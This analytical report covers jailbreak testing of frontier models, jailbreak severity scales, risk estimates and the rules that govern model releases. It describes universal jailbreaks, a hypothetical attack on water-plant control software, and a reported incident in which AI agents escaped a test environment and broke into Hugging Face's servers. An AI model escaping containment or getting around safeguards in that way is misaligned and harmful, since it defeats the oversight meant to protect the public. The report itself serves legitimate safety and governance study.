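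Still, the classifier may have been necessary for Fable 5's return. Sacks had said that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, and the company did so while working with officials. The government would have struggled to approve the model if the reported technique still worked. Officials therefore probably wanted evidence of a fix, but we don't know whether they relied on the 99% figure, CAISI's tests or something else.

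The comparison with weaker models works better as an argument against the original order than as an explanation of why the government changed its mind. Anthropic had already made that argument on 12 June, naming GPT-5.5, and officials rejected it. They may have found it more convincing after reviewing the evidence for two weeks. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (James, 2026) says the order was withdrawn "after testing confirmed weaker models could do the same thing". That sequence is right, but the published test results came from Anthropic, and the reported parts of Lutnick's letter don't mention them.

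Concerns other than the jailbreak probably influenced both decisions. The news site Semafor reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion mattered, a promise to report malicious activity would address it better than a classifier on Fable 5. Security professionals also criticized the government, which faced a possible legal challenge. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

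Lutnick also wrote that the review was meant to "ensure alignment across the U.S. Government". The commentary *Fable 6 The Return of the King* interprets this to mean that several agencies had to approve, starting with Commerce and the Pentagon. If so, a test result could have helped officials agree even if none of them gave it as the reason.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic's commitments were the formal basis for lifting the controls, and that the new classifier was probably necessary in practice for Fable 5's return. There is no public evidence that the government required the classifier to reach a particular block rate, or that a rate of 95% would have changed its decision.

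### Did later testing support the decision?

Tests after the return found no sign that Fable 5 was easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI's leaderboard search in July found no universal jailbreak of it, but didn't cover the repair of large programs or an attacker who adapts to the new classifier. The outside firms that tested Fable 5.1 before its September launch also found no universal jailbreak, but that is a different model with different rules.

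In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the top level of a severity scale that Anthropic drafted after the suspension, so the finding doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks.

These results support the decision to let the public use the model again. They don't confirm the 99% figure, because none of them came from retesting Amazon's technique, or adapted versions of it, against the classifier that Anthropic added in June. The experiment on harder code is also still missing, so we can't tell whether the technique could have reached the abilities that worried the government.

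Moussouris had predicted that a fix would burden defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argued that it had. Anthropic itself had warned of more false positives. Attackers could use other models that find the same flaws. Moussouris had also said that the behaviour couldn't be fixed, but if Anthropic's figure is right, she was partly wrong.

Two months later, Anthropic removed much of the restriction. Fable 5.1's rules allow most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, which was to find flaws in source code. Anthropic loosened the rules even though it considered the new model better at cyber tasks. The change fits Anthropic's original view that finding such flaws was low-risk, but it doesn't show that the government had come to agree, because Anthropic made the decision itself.

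## How do test results enter release decisions and law?

Developers mostly decide for themselves how strong a model's safeguards must be and whether they are strong enough, which is why Anthropic could loosen Fable 5.1's safeguards on its own authority. The leading developers publish policies on how they make these decisions. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, these policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if a model gains dangerous abilities before the safeguards for them are ready.

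### Company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it could open up new routes to such harm. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

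GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, so it slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Its evidence included the 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreak prompts. But OpenAI didn't state a minimum refusal rate or attack time for release, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the results would have had to be to delay it further.

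OpenAI decides internally whether to release a model. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how staff write up the evidence in a Safeguards Report, which a Safety Advisory Group reviews together with a report on the model's capabilities. The group makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside testers can supply evidence for the report, but they do not make the recommendation or the decision.

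OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the company's current systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release.

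Anthropic's thresholds are narrower. The first weapons threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these models, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with red-teaming, bug bounties and controls on who gets exemptions. The policy doesn't explain how to compare the robustness of two classifiers. Published block rates can be used for this only if someone has run the same attacks against both.

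A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic thinks developers of such models should show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as those for the first threshold, applied to more kinds of request. It argues that it can't commit to the stricter standard alone, because if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

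Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which was stricter than the current one, Anthropic could release a model that had crossed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The current policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it didn't require the safeguards that the US government objected to in June 2026 as a condition of release, although Anthropic had treated them as essential.

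Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the safeguards are adequate. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve a decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. OpenAI has a related clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Weak safeguards on a competitor's model could therefore give either company a reason to accept weaker safeguards on its own models.

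Outsiders can review Anthropic's risk reports, which appear every three to six months rather than with each release. A review is required if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and its public version omits important information. Reviewers get the report within a week of its going to the board, after executives have approved it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the process doesn't let them block a model's release. Anthropic hopes that outside reviews will eventually be finished before the board sees the reports.

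Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the levels for misuse can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case for it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In an "inability" case, the developer uses capability tests to argue that the model can't do the dangerous thing at all. Once the model can do it, the developer needs a "control" case, which uses safeguard tests to support the argument that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

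None of the three companies lets an outside tester stop a release. Outside testers influence releases by finding problems that the developer then chooses to fix, or by publishing their findings. UK AISI was still improving its attack on Fable 5 when Anthropic launched the model. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards, but UK AISI was unable to verify the final version.

### From attack time to an estimate of risk

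Calling safeguards "sufficient" is vague unless the developer states how much risk remains and how much it will accept. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' safety case for a hypothetical developer tries to quantify both. Its claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a fixed limit.

Clymer and colleagues begin with the people who might try. Their model of the yearly risk is

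risk = a × D × average chance of success

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The average depends on how long people are willing to keep trying and how likely they are to succeed in that time. Experts estimate all of this for three situations: no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and an assistant with them. The risk that the developer is responsible for is the difference between the third situation and the first.

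The red team's results come in through time. Suppose a novice makes Q requests per day and needs r requests in total. Without safeguards, this takes r/Q days. With safeguards, it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time needed to get all r requests past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker ends up with the same chance of success, only later:

chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

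For example, someone who makes three requests a day needs 30 days for 90 requests. If getting them past the safeguards takes another 60 days, this person needs 90 days in total. The safeguards reduce the risk because many people will have given up by then.

In an invented example, 100 people try to build a weapon each year. Of these, 80 give up after one month, 15 after three months and 5 after six. Each month of useful work with the AI assistant takes two more months of jailbreaking.

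| | Chance after 1 month (80 people) | After 3 months (15 people) | After 6 months (5 people) | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.065 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 10% | 2.05 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0.30 |

In this example, three months of effort with safeguards gives the same 1% chance of success as one month without them, and six months gives the same 3% chance as two months. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of useful work, so people who give up after a month fail, because safeguards limit them to about ten days of it. The assistant adds almost two successful attacks per year without safeguards and about 0.24 with them, on top of the 0.065 that would happen anyway. If the developer's limit were 0.5, it could release the assistant only with safeguards.

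This calculation doesn't include a block rate. To use one, the developer would have to convert it into time. A 99% block rate could be nearly worthless or very good protection, depending on how long each block delays the attacker. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 100 on average to get each request through. This adds less than two hours if each attempt takes a minute, but more than three months if the attacker loses an account with every block and needs a day to replace it.

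The estimate also has to hold after release, when far more people are looking for jailbreaks and someone may share one that works. Anyone who has it can then evade the safeguards in almost no time. In the invented case, the added risk would rise from 0.24 to nearly two successful attacks per year, about four times the limit.

The risk wouldn't climb at once after a jailbreak, because attackers still need weeks or months to do the rest of the work. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. The developer in their example commits to fixing such a problem within one month of identifying it, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant. That leaves about two months to notice the jailbreak. To do so, the developer relies on its red team and bug bounty, and buys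 jailbreaks on black markets once they become cheap enough for a novice. It also retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found.

Clymer and colleagues don't rank their assumptions, but the most important seems to be that the developer will notice a working jailbreak and respond before attackers can make full use of it. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, so a developer should expect someone to eventually find one and share it. From then on, the argument depends on how quickly the developer responds. A small group that kept a jailbreak to itself for three months could use up the whole margin without the developer noticing.

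The number of attempts per year is probably the least certain input. If it were 300 instead of 100, the added risk in the invented case would triple to about 0.7 and exceed the limit. A developer can assume a high number to allow for this, though Clymer and colleagues warn that too many cautious assumptions would lead to false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and accept that some of its assumptions are false. For instance, it treats time as the only thing the assistant changes, and it covers only novices.

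The method works best when an attacker needs the model's help for weeks, as with a biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to do serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. This is a serious gap for cybersecurity, where an attack may take hours or days, so a one-month response would come too late.

OpenAI doesn't think it can fully produce safety cases yet. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The document covers accidents during training, not misuse by customers, but estimating misuse has the added difficulty that attackers adapt.

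### Two scales for a jailbreak

When someone reports a jailbreak after release, the developer and the government need to know how bad it is, and there was no agreed way to say so when the dispute over Fable 5 began. Two proposals appeared in the last week of June 2026. Anthropic suggested scoring a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
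- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skilled effort and how few retries it takes to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can get hold of it.

CNAS, the Washington think tank, also proposed four:

- **Universality:** whether it works for one prompt, for many in one domain, or across several domains.
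- **Depth:** whether it works for a single answer, for a longer conversation, or for an agent carrying out a long task.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting help is, with a low score for abilities that are already available.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

Three criteria in the Anthropic and CNAS scales roughly match: capability gain with unlocks, breadth with universality, and discoverability with diffusion. Only CNAS's scale includes depth, and only Anthropic's includes ease of weaponization.

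Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in the control software of water plants, and no other available model or tool can find these flaws. The jailbreak works only for this kind of software, and each use takes a specialist two days of careful prompting. The model then carries out the whole attack as an agent. At first only the team that discovered the technique knows about it. Then someone posts a finished prompt online that works on the first try.

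| Criterion | While private | After the prompt is online |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: capability gain | High | High |
| Anthropic: breadth | Low | Low |
| Anthropic: ease of weaponization | Low | High |
| Anthropic: discoverability | Low | High |
| CNAS: unlocks | High | High |
| CNAS: universality | Low | Low |
| CNAS: depth | High | High |
| CNAS: diffusion | Low | High |

While the technique is private, it scores high on one of Anthropic's criteria and two of CNAS's. Once it is published, it scores high on three of each, so publication makes a bigger difference on Anthropic's scale. CNAS's scale shows the danger earlier in this case because it includes the ability to complete a long attack, which is already rated high before publication. An overall rating would depend on how the criteria are weighted. With equal weights, the private technique would look fairly minor on Anthropic's scale,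 which seems wrong for something that could let one capable group shut down a city's water.

According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic's draft partly deals with this by counting a technique as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available, or greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack needs. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that found the flaw before then would have given attackers a major advantage. Finding it today would give them none, because ordinary scanners can do it. The score for the same behaviour can therefore fall over time, and two people can disagree about it if they compare the model with different tools.

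The June dispute over Fable 5 was largely about this one criterion, and a shared scale would have made that clear sooner.

The two scales also serve different users. Anthropic wrote its scale mainly to decide how quickly a developer should react, and promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. CNAS wants two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to take in reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models, and then rate the risk. The response would range from a patch, through broader changes to the safeguards and identity checks for users, to cutting off public access. The government could also protect the likely targets, and in the invented case, warning the water companies might do more good than anything done to the model.

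### What became of the industry framework

Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a draft for comment within days. The draft covers only cybersecurity. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels run from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI, which Anthropic hadn't named as a partner, wrote in September that it was also working on a common rating system with others in the industry.

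In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard that security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond to three of Anthropic's four criteria, so the system may well have grown out of the same work. Five months after the announcement, no government had committed to acting on the scores.

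CVSS is an encouraging precedent because competing companies use it. But a software flaw usually behaves the same way in every test, while a jailbreak may work on one try in three and stop working after the next classifier update. A jailbreak score therefore needs a date and a success rate.

### What the law requires

Few binding rules mention outside tests of safeguards, and none sets a block rate that a model must reach. The main instruments in Europe and the United States are the following:

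| Instrument | Is it binding? | Outside testing of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Requires adversarial testing, which the developer can do itself |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers choose whether to sign | Signatories use independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Developers must publish their approach to third-party assessment |
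| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Follows the Californian model |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Directs federal agencies | Companies' part in testing appears to be voluntary |
| Agreements with CAISI and UK AISI | No | Developers give access to models and safeguards |

The EU's code goes furthest. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their most capable models. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. If a developer relies on safeguards to call the risk acceptable, the evaluations must also cover how well those safeguards work and whether people can get round them. Signatories promise to release a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. The developer makes that judgment, so a bad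 result from an evaluator doesn't by itself block a release.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. This is the clearest legal route in the table from a failed safeguard test to a model's withdrawal from the market.

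California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. With each new model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, but they must follow their own published frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary promise of outside testing therefore becomes enforceable once it is in the framework, which also gives developers a reason to promise little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such framework, and covers both "catastrophic" risks under the Californian law and "systemic" risks under the European one.

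New York's legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53, which contains no such ban.

Federal arrangements are looser. The order of 2 June, on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", provides for a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part. It describes this and its other promises to the government as its own commitments, and the future industry standard as voluntary. When OpenAI told the administration about Astra in August, a White House official said it had done so "voluntarily", which suggests the order created no general duty to report. OpenAI also calls its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI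 voluntary. A developer can decline to give these institutes access, limit what they see, or release a model before they finish testing it.

In the United States, however, Anthropic has had strong reasons since June to cooperate with testers, even if no law requires it. The Commerce Department could reimpose its export controls if the company broke its commitments.

### Should governments be able to block a release?

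The case for a power to block releases starts with the developers' conflict of interest. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal policy, objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Under the proposal, federal agencies would define hazard levels, as they do for nuclear facilities, and specify the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as supervisors do at large banks, and check the safeguards while the companies are still making their decisions.

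Anthropic supports part of this. Its policy says that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to justify the safety of their models and whether their justifications are adequate. This follows from its argument about competition, since a company can adopt a stricter standard more easily if its rivals have to meet it too. After its experience in June, Anthropic also wants any government role in releases to follow a durable and transparent process. OpenAI's position is less specific. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. Governments could do all of that and still leave the final release decision to the developer.

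Opponents can cite the US government's order against Fable 5, which many security professionals thought took a useful tool away from defenders over a result that weaker models could reproduce. Blocking a model also does little good if attackers can get similar help elsewhere. And the officials who decide may know less about the safeguards than the developer's staff, especially if they have only days to review them.

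Much of the disagreement is about what evidence would justify blocking a model's release. A universal jailbreak can't be enough, because the government would then have to block every leading model. If the government set a minimum block rate, a company could easily meet it by testing against weak attacks. An estimate of total risk, like that of Clymer and colleagues, is closer to what a government cares about, but a company could dispute every expert judgement in it, beginning with the number of attackers.

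A more modest test, such as FAR.AI's minimum standard for known and easily found jailbreaks, seems easier to defend. An examiner could run the same attacks on every model, and developers would know in advance what they had to pass. Such a test would have separated Grok 4.5 from Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in FAR.AI's July search. However, a skilled attacker might still get past the safeguards of a model that passed.

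A government that finds a serious jailbreak in a hosted model can demand a fix or a withdrawal after release, as the Commerce Department did, so a mistaken approval is partly reversible. The argument for blocking before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. Their safeguards are also the easiest to remove, so a high block rate on the developer's own servers means the least for them.

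## What can an outside tester not verify?

An outside tester can prove that a safeguard can fail by finding one jailbreak, but can't verify that none exist, because far more attacks are possible than anyone can try. The rule of three limits the success rate only for attacks like those in the test. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, for example, but their result is compatible with about 0.3% of the 100 million possible combinations, or about 300,000, being universal jailbreaks. At the $3.70 per combination that they spent on Grok 4.5, trying every combination on one model would cost about $370 million and still wouldn't cover adaptive or entirely new attacks.

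FAR.AI's search also found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July 2026. By 3 August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) had cited a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. The two findings don't conflict, because FAR.AI had tried only a small sample of static attacks.

The usual reply is that a safeguard only has to make jailbreaking take enough time and effort that most attackers give up or get caught, and that a failed search is evidence that it does. The risk estimate by Clymer and colleagues, for example, depends on how long a jailbreak takes to find and doesn't assume that none exists.

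There is some evidence that a low-effort random search finds the right weak spots. The ten combinations of model and domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in nearly the same order by attack success rate whether the attacks were random or expert-built (a rank correlation of 0.93). But both sets of attacks used the same 67 techniques, so we can't infer from the correlation how an attacker with a new technique would do.

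If a tester searches for a jailbreak and fails, the result shows how hard it was to find one on the date of the test, for attackers who search in a similar way. The result may no longer hold once someone publishes a better technique or a ready-made jailbreak.

### Do users get the system that was tested?

UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards but couldn't verify OpenAI's subsequent fixes, so there is no independent evidence that the new safeguards work. According to Digital Watch, a configuration issue prevented verification, and The Decoder reports that the issue was in the version OpenAI deployed. The obstacle seems to have been technical rather than a refusal of access.

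System cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's safety, can leave smaller gaps between the tested and the deployed system. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says its results come from offline tests unless it notes otherwise. It also treats most of these results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model in a setting that uses more computation. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate work, but it relies on OpenAI's judgement about when the setting matters.

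Testers try to match the real product as closely as they can. SecureBio assesses pre-release versions, where possible with the tools, reasoning settings and safeguards that users will get.

Even on the live product, a tester may not get the same treatment as other users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester who sends hundreds of requests about nerve agents from one account may well be flagged. Unless OpenAI exempts the account, the tester then measures stricter behaviour than a criminal with a new account would encounter.

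A test result may also stop being accurate when the classifier changes, because retraining can change the score of any request, not just those that prompted the change. Suppose 10 of a tester's 1,000 attempts got past the old classifier, and the retrained one stops all 10. The new block rate isn't necessarily 100%, because the retrained classifier may let through some of the 990 attempts that the old one stopped. OpenAI replays earlier jailbreaks against new versions, which would show whether any of the 10 worked again, but not whether any of the 990 now got through. To find out, the tester would have to send all 1,000 again, and even this wouldn't cover attacks adapted to the new classifier.

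Changing the threshold has a similar effect, so any block rate for Fable 5's biology safeguards from before Anthropic's August 2026 update describes a system that no longer exists. Old results can underrate the current safeguards as well as overrate them, because developers also fix weaknesses.

### Bans, monitoring and other platforms

In most safeguard tests, the tester sends prompts and grades the answers. This doesn't measure how soon the developer would notice an attacker and close the account. To find out, a tester could open ordinary accounts, misuse them without warning the developer, and record how long each one stayed open. GAO's covert investigators did this on a small scale. They could see whether an account stayed open, but not how many other attackers the monitoring missed or how many innocent users it banned. Only the developer has the data to estimate those numbers, though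 it can't count the attackers it never noticed.

Testing a model in one product doesn't test its safeguards in others. Developers may offer the same model through an app, an API, other companies' cloud platforms and programmes for vetted customers, each with different safeguards.

The research organisation GovAI proposes ways to close some of these gaps for biology. In GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), researchers make seven recommendations:

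1. Report how safeguards do on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and false positive rates on harmless prompts.
2. Use a standard way of reporting how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do.
3. Report on each major deployment configuration, not once per model.
4. Specify how the requirements get stricter as a model gives more help with biology, even within one capability tier.
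5. Report how new findings lead to a reassessment of the safeguards and to updates.
6. Introduce access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other forms of oversight if such a programme relaxes the restrictions on the model itself.

Reporting on each configuration would help most with differences between platforms, and regular reassessments would help readers recognise outdated results. Account checks and monitoring are harder to evaluate. GovAI notes that today's evaluations largely focus on the model and don't cover all of these other safeguards. It outlines questions for assessing every layer and a way to combine the answers into "safeguard levels", which indicate the kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. A single level would be easy to compare across companies, but a strong layer could hide a weak one, so readers would also need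 the results for each layer. Reports that developers write themselves would still need to be checked.

### Who pays, and who approves the report?

Developers mostly choose whether to give outsiders access, and they set the terms. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a firm that hopes to test the next model still has a reason not to embarrass its client.

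Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. In one contract excerpt that OpenAI has published, confidential information includes anything a tester discovers by using a non-public model, and each unreleased version counts as non-public. If a tester breaks a pre-release version and OpenAI then launches a slightly different one, the finding seems to stay confidential under this wording unless OpenAI agrees to its release. Another excerpt limits most confidentiality duties to two years, except for trade secrets.

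Outside testers can still publish some findings under these terms. METR, Irregular (a security company) and Apollo Research (which studies whether AI models deceive their developers) have all published reports after OpenAI's review. SecureBio has also released a report on GPT-5.5 independently of the developer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before findings are published.

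That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. They will mainly study how models behave during training and internal use, not whether customers can jailbreak them. But the terms of the assessments show how much control a developer keeps over outsiders, even those with unusually deep access.

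Transluce, a non-profit research lab, isn't taking payment for its pilot with OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it can tell the public which requests OpenAI turned down and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

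Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

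Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but thought the programme didn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access isn't "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

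The field is also small, so testers often have ties to the companies they test and to each other. According to AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*, FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release and for the EU's AI Office afterwards, and Gleave sits on METR's board. Readers should know about such ties, although they don't show that a result is biased. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under.

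### The dismissals at OpenAI

Von Arx argues that outside testers need to talk to employees because employees point out what the testers have missed. Partly for that reason, a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 is relevant here, although it wasn't about jailbreak tests. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang.

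Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. OpenAI told Wang it was firing her because she had accessed an executive's email. She replies that she was given the access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

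OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but didn't give details or link the dismissals to METR.

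Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what OpenAI's investigation found. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR is one of the four assessors chosen in November. They also feared that outside auditors would get much less access. The November terms are narrower than Altman's promise, but there is no public evidence that the firings are the reason.

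Whatever the reason for the firings, employees who don't know what they can tell outside testers will probably tell them less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company protect information that really is sensitive.

### Reporting a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a jailbreak but has no contract with the developer may have trouble getting the developer to listen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report one. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both rely on bug bounties that researchers must apply to join. Participants sign agreements that can keep a finding secret indefinitely. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose a jailbreak without its consent, even after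 the company has fixed it, and it isn't clear that a participant could warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, arguing that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also found that users cannot describe a technique through the buttons.

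Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from acknowledging reports, since a record that a company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. That is plausible, but an outside tester could not tell whether the cause was fear of lawsuits or an understaffed safety team.

If a developer can announce that a bounty found nothing but keep a successful jailbreak confidential, published results will make safeguards look stronger than they are. Developers also grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria that researchers can't see.

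There is a strong case for some confidentiality, however. Anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it, and it may work on other companies' models too. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce therefore treats universal jailbreaks like serious software flaws and reports them to the developer before telling the public. Non-disclosure agreements can also help testers, because companies are more willing to share internal policies and unreleased models with people who have promised to keep them secret.

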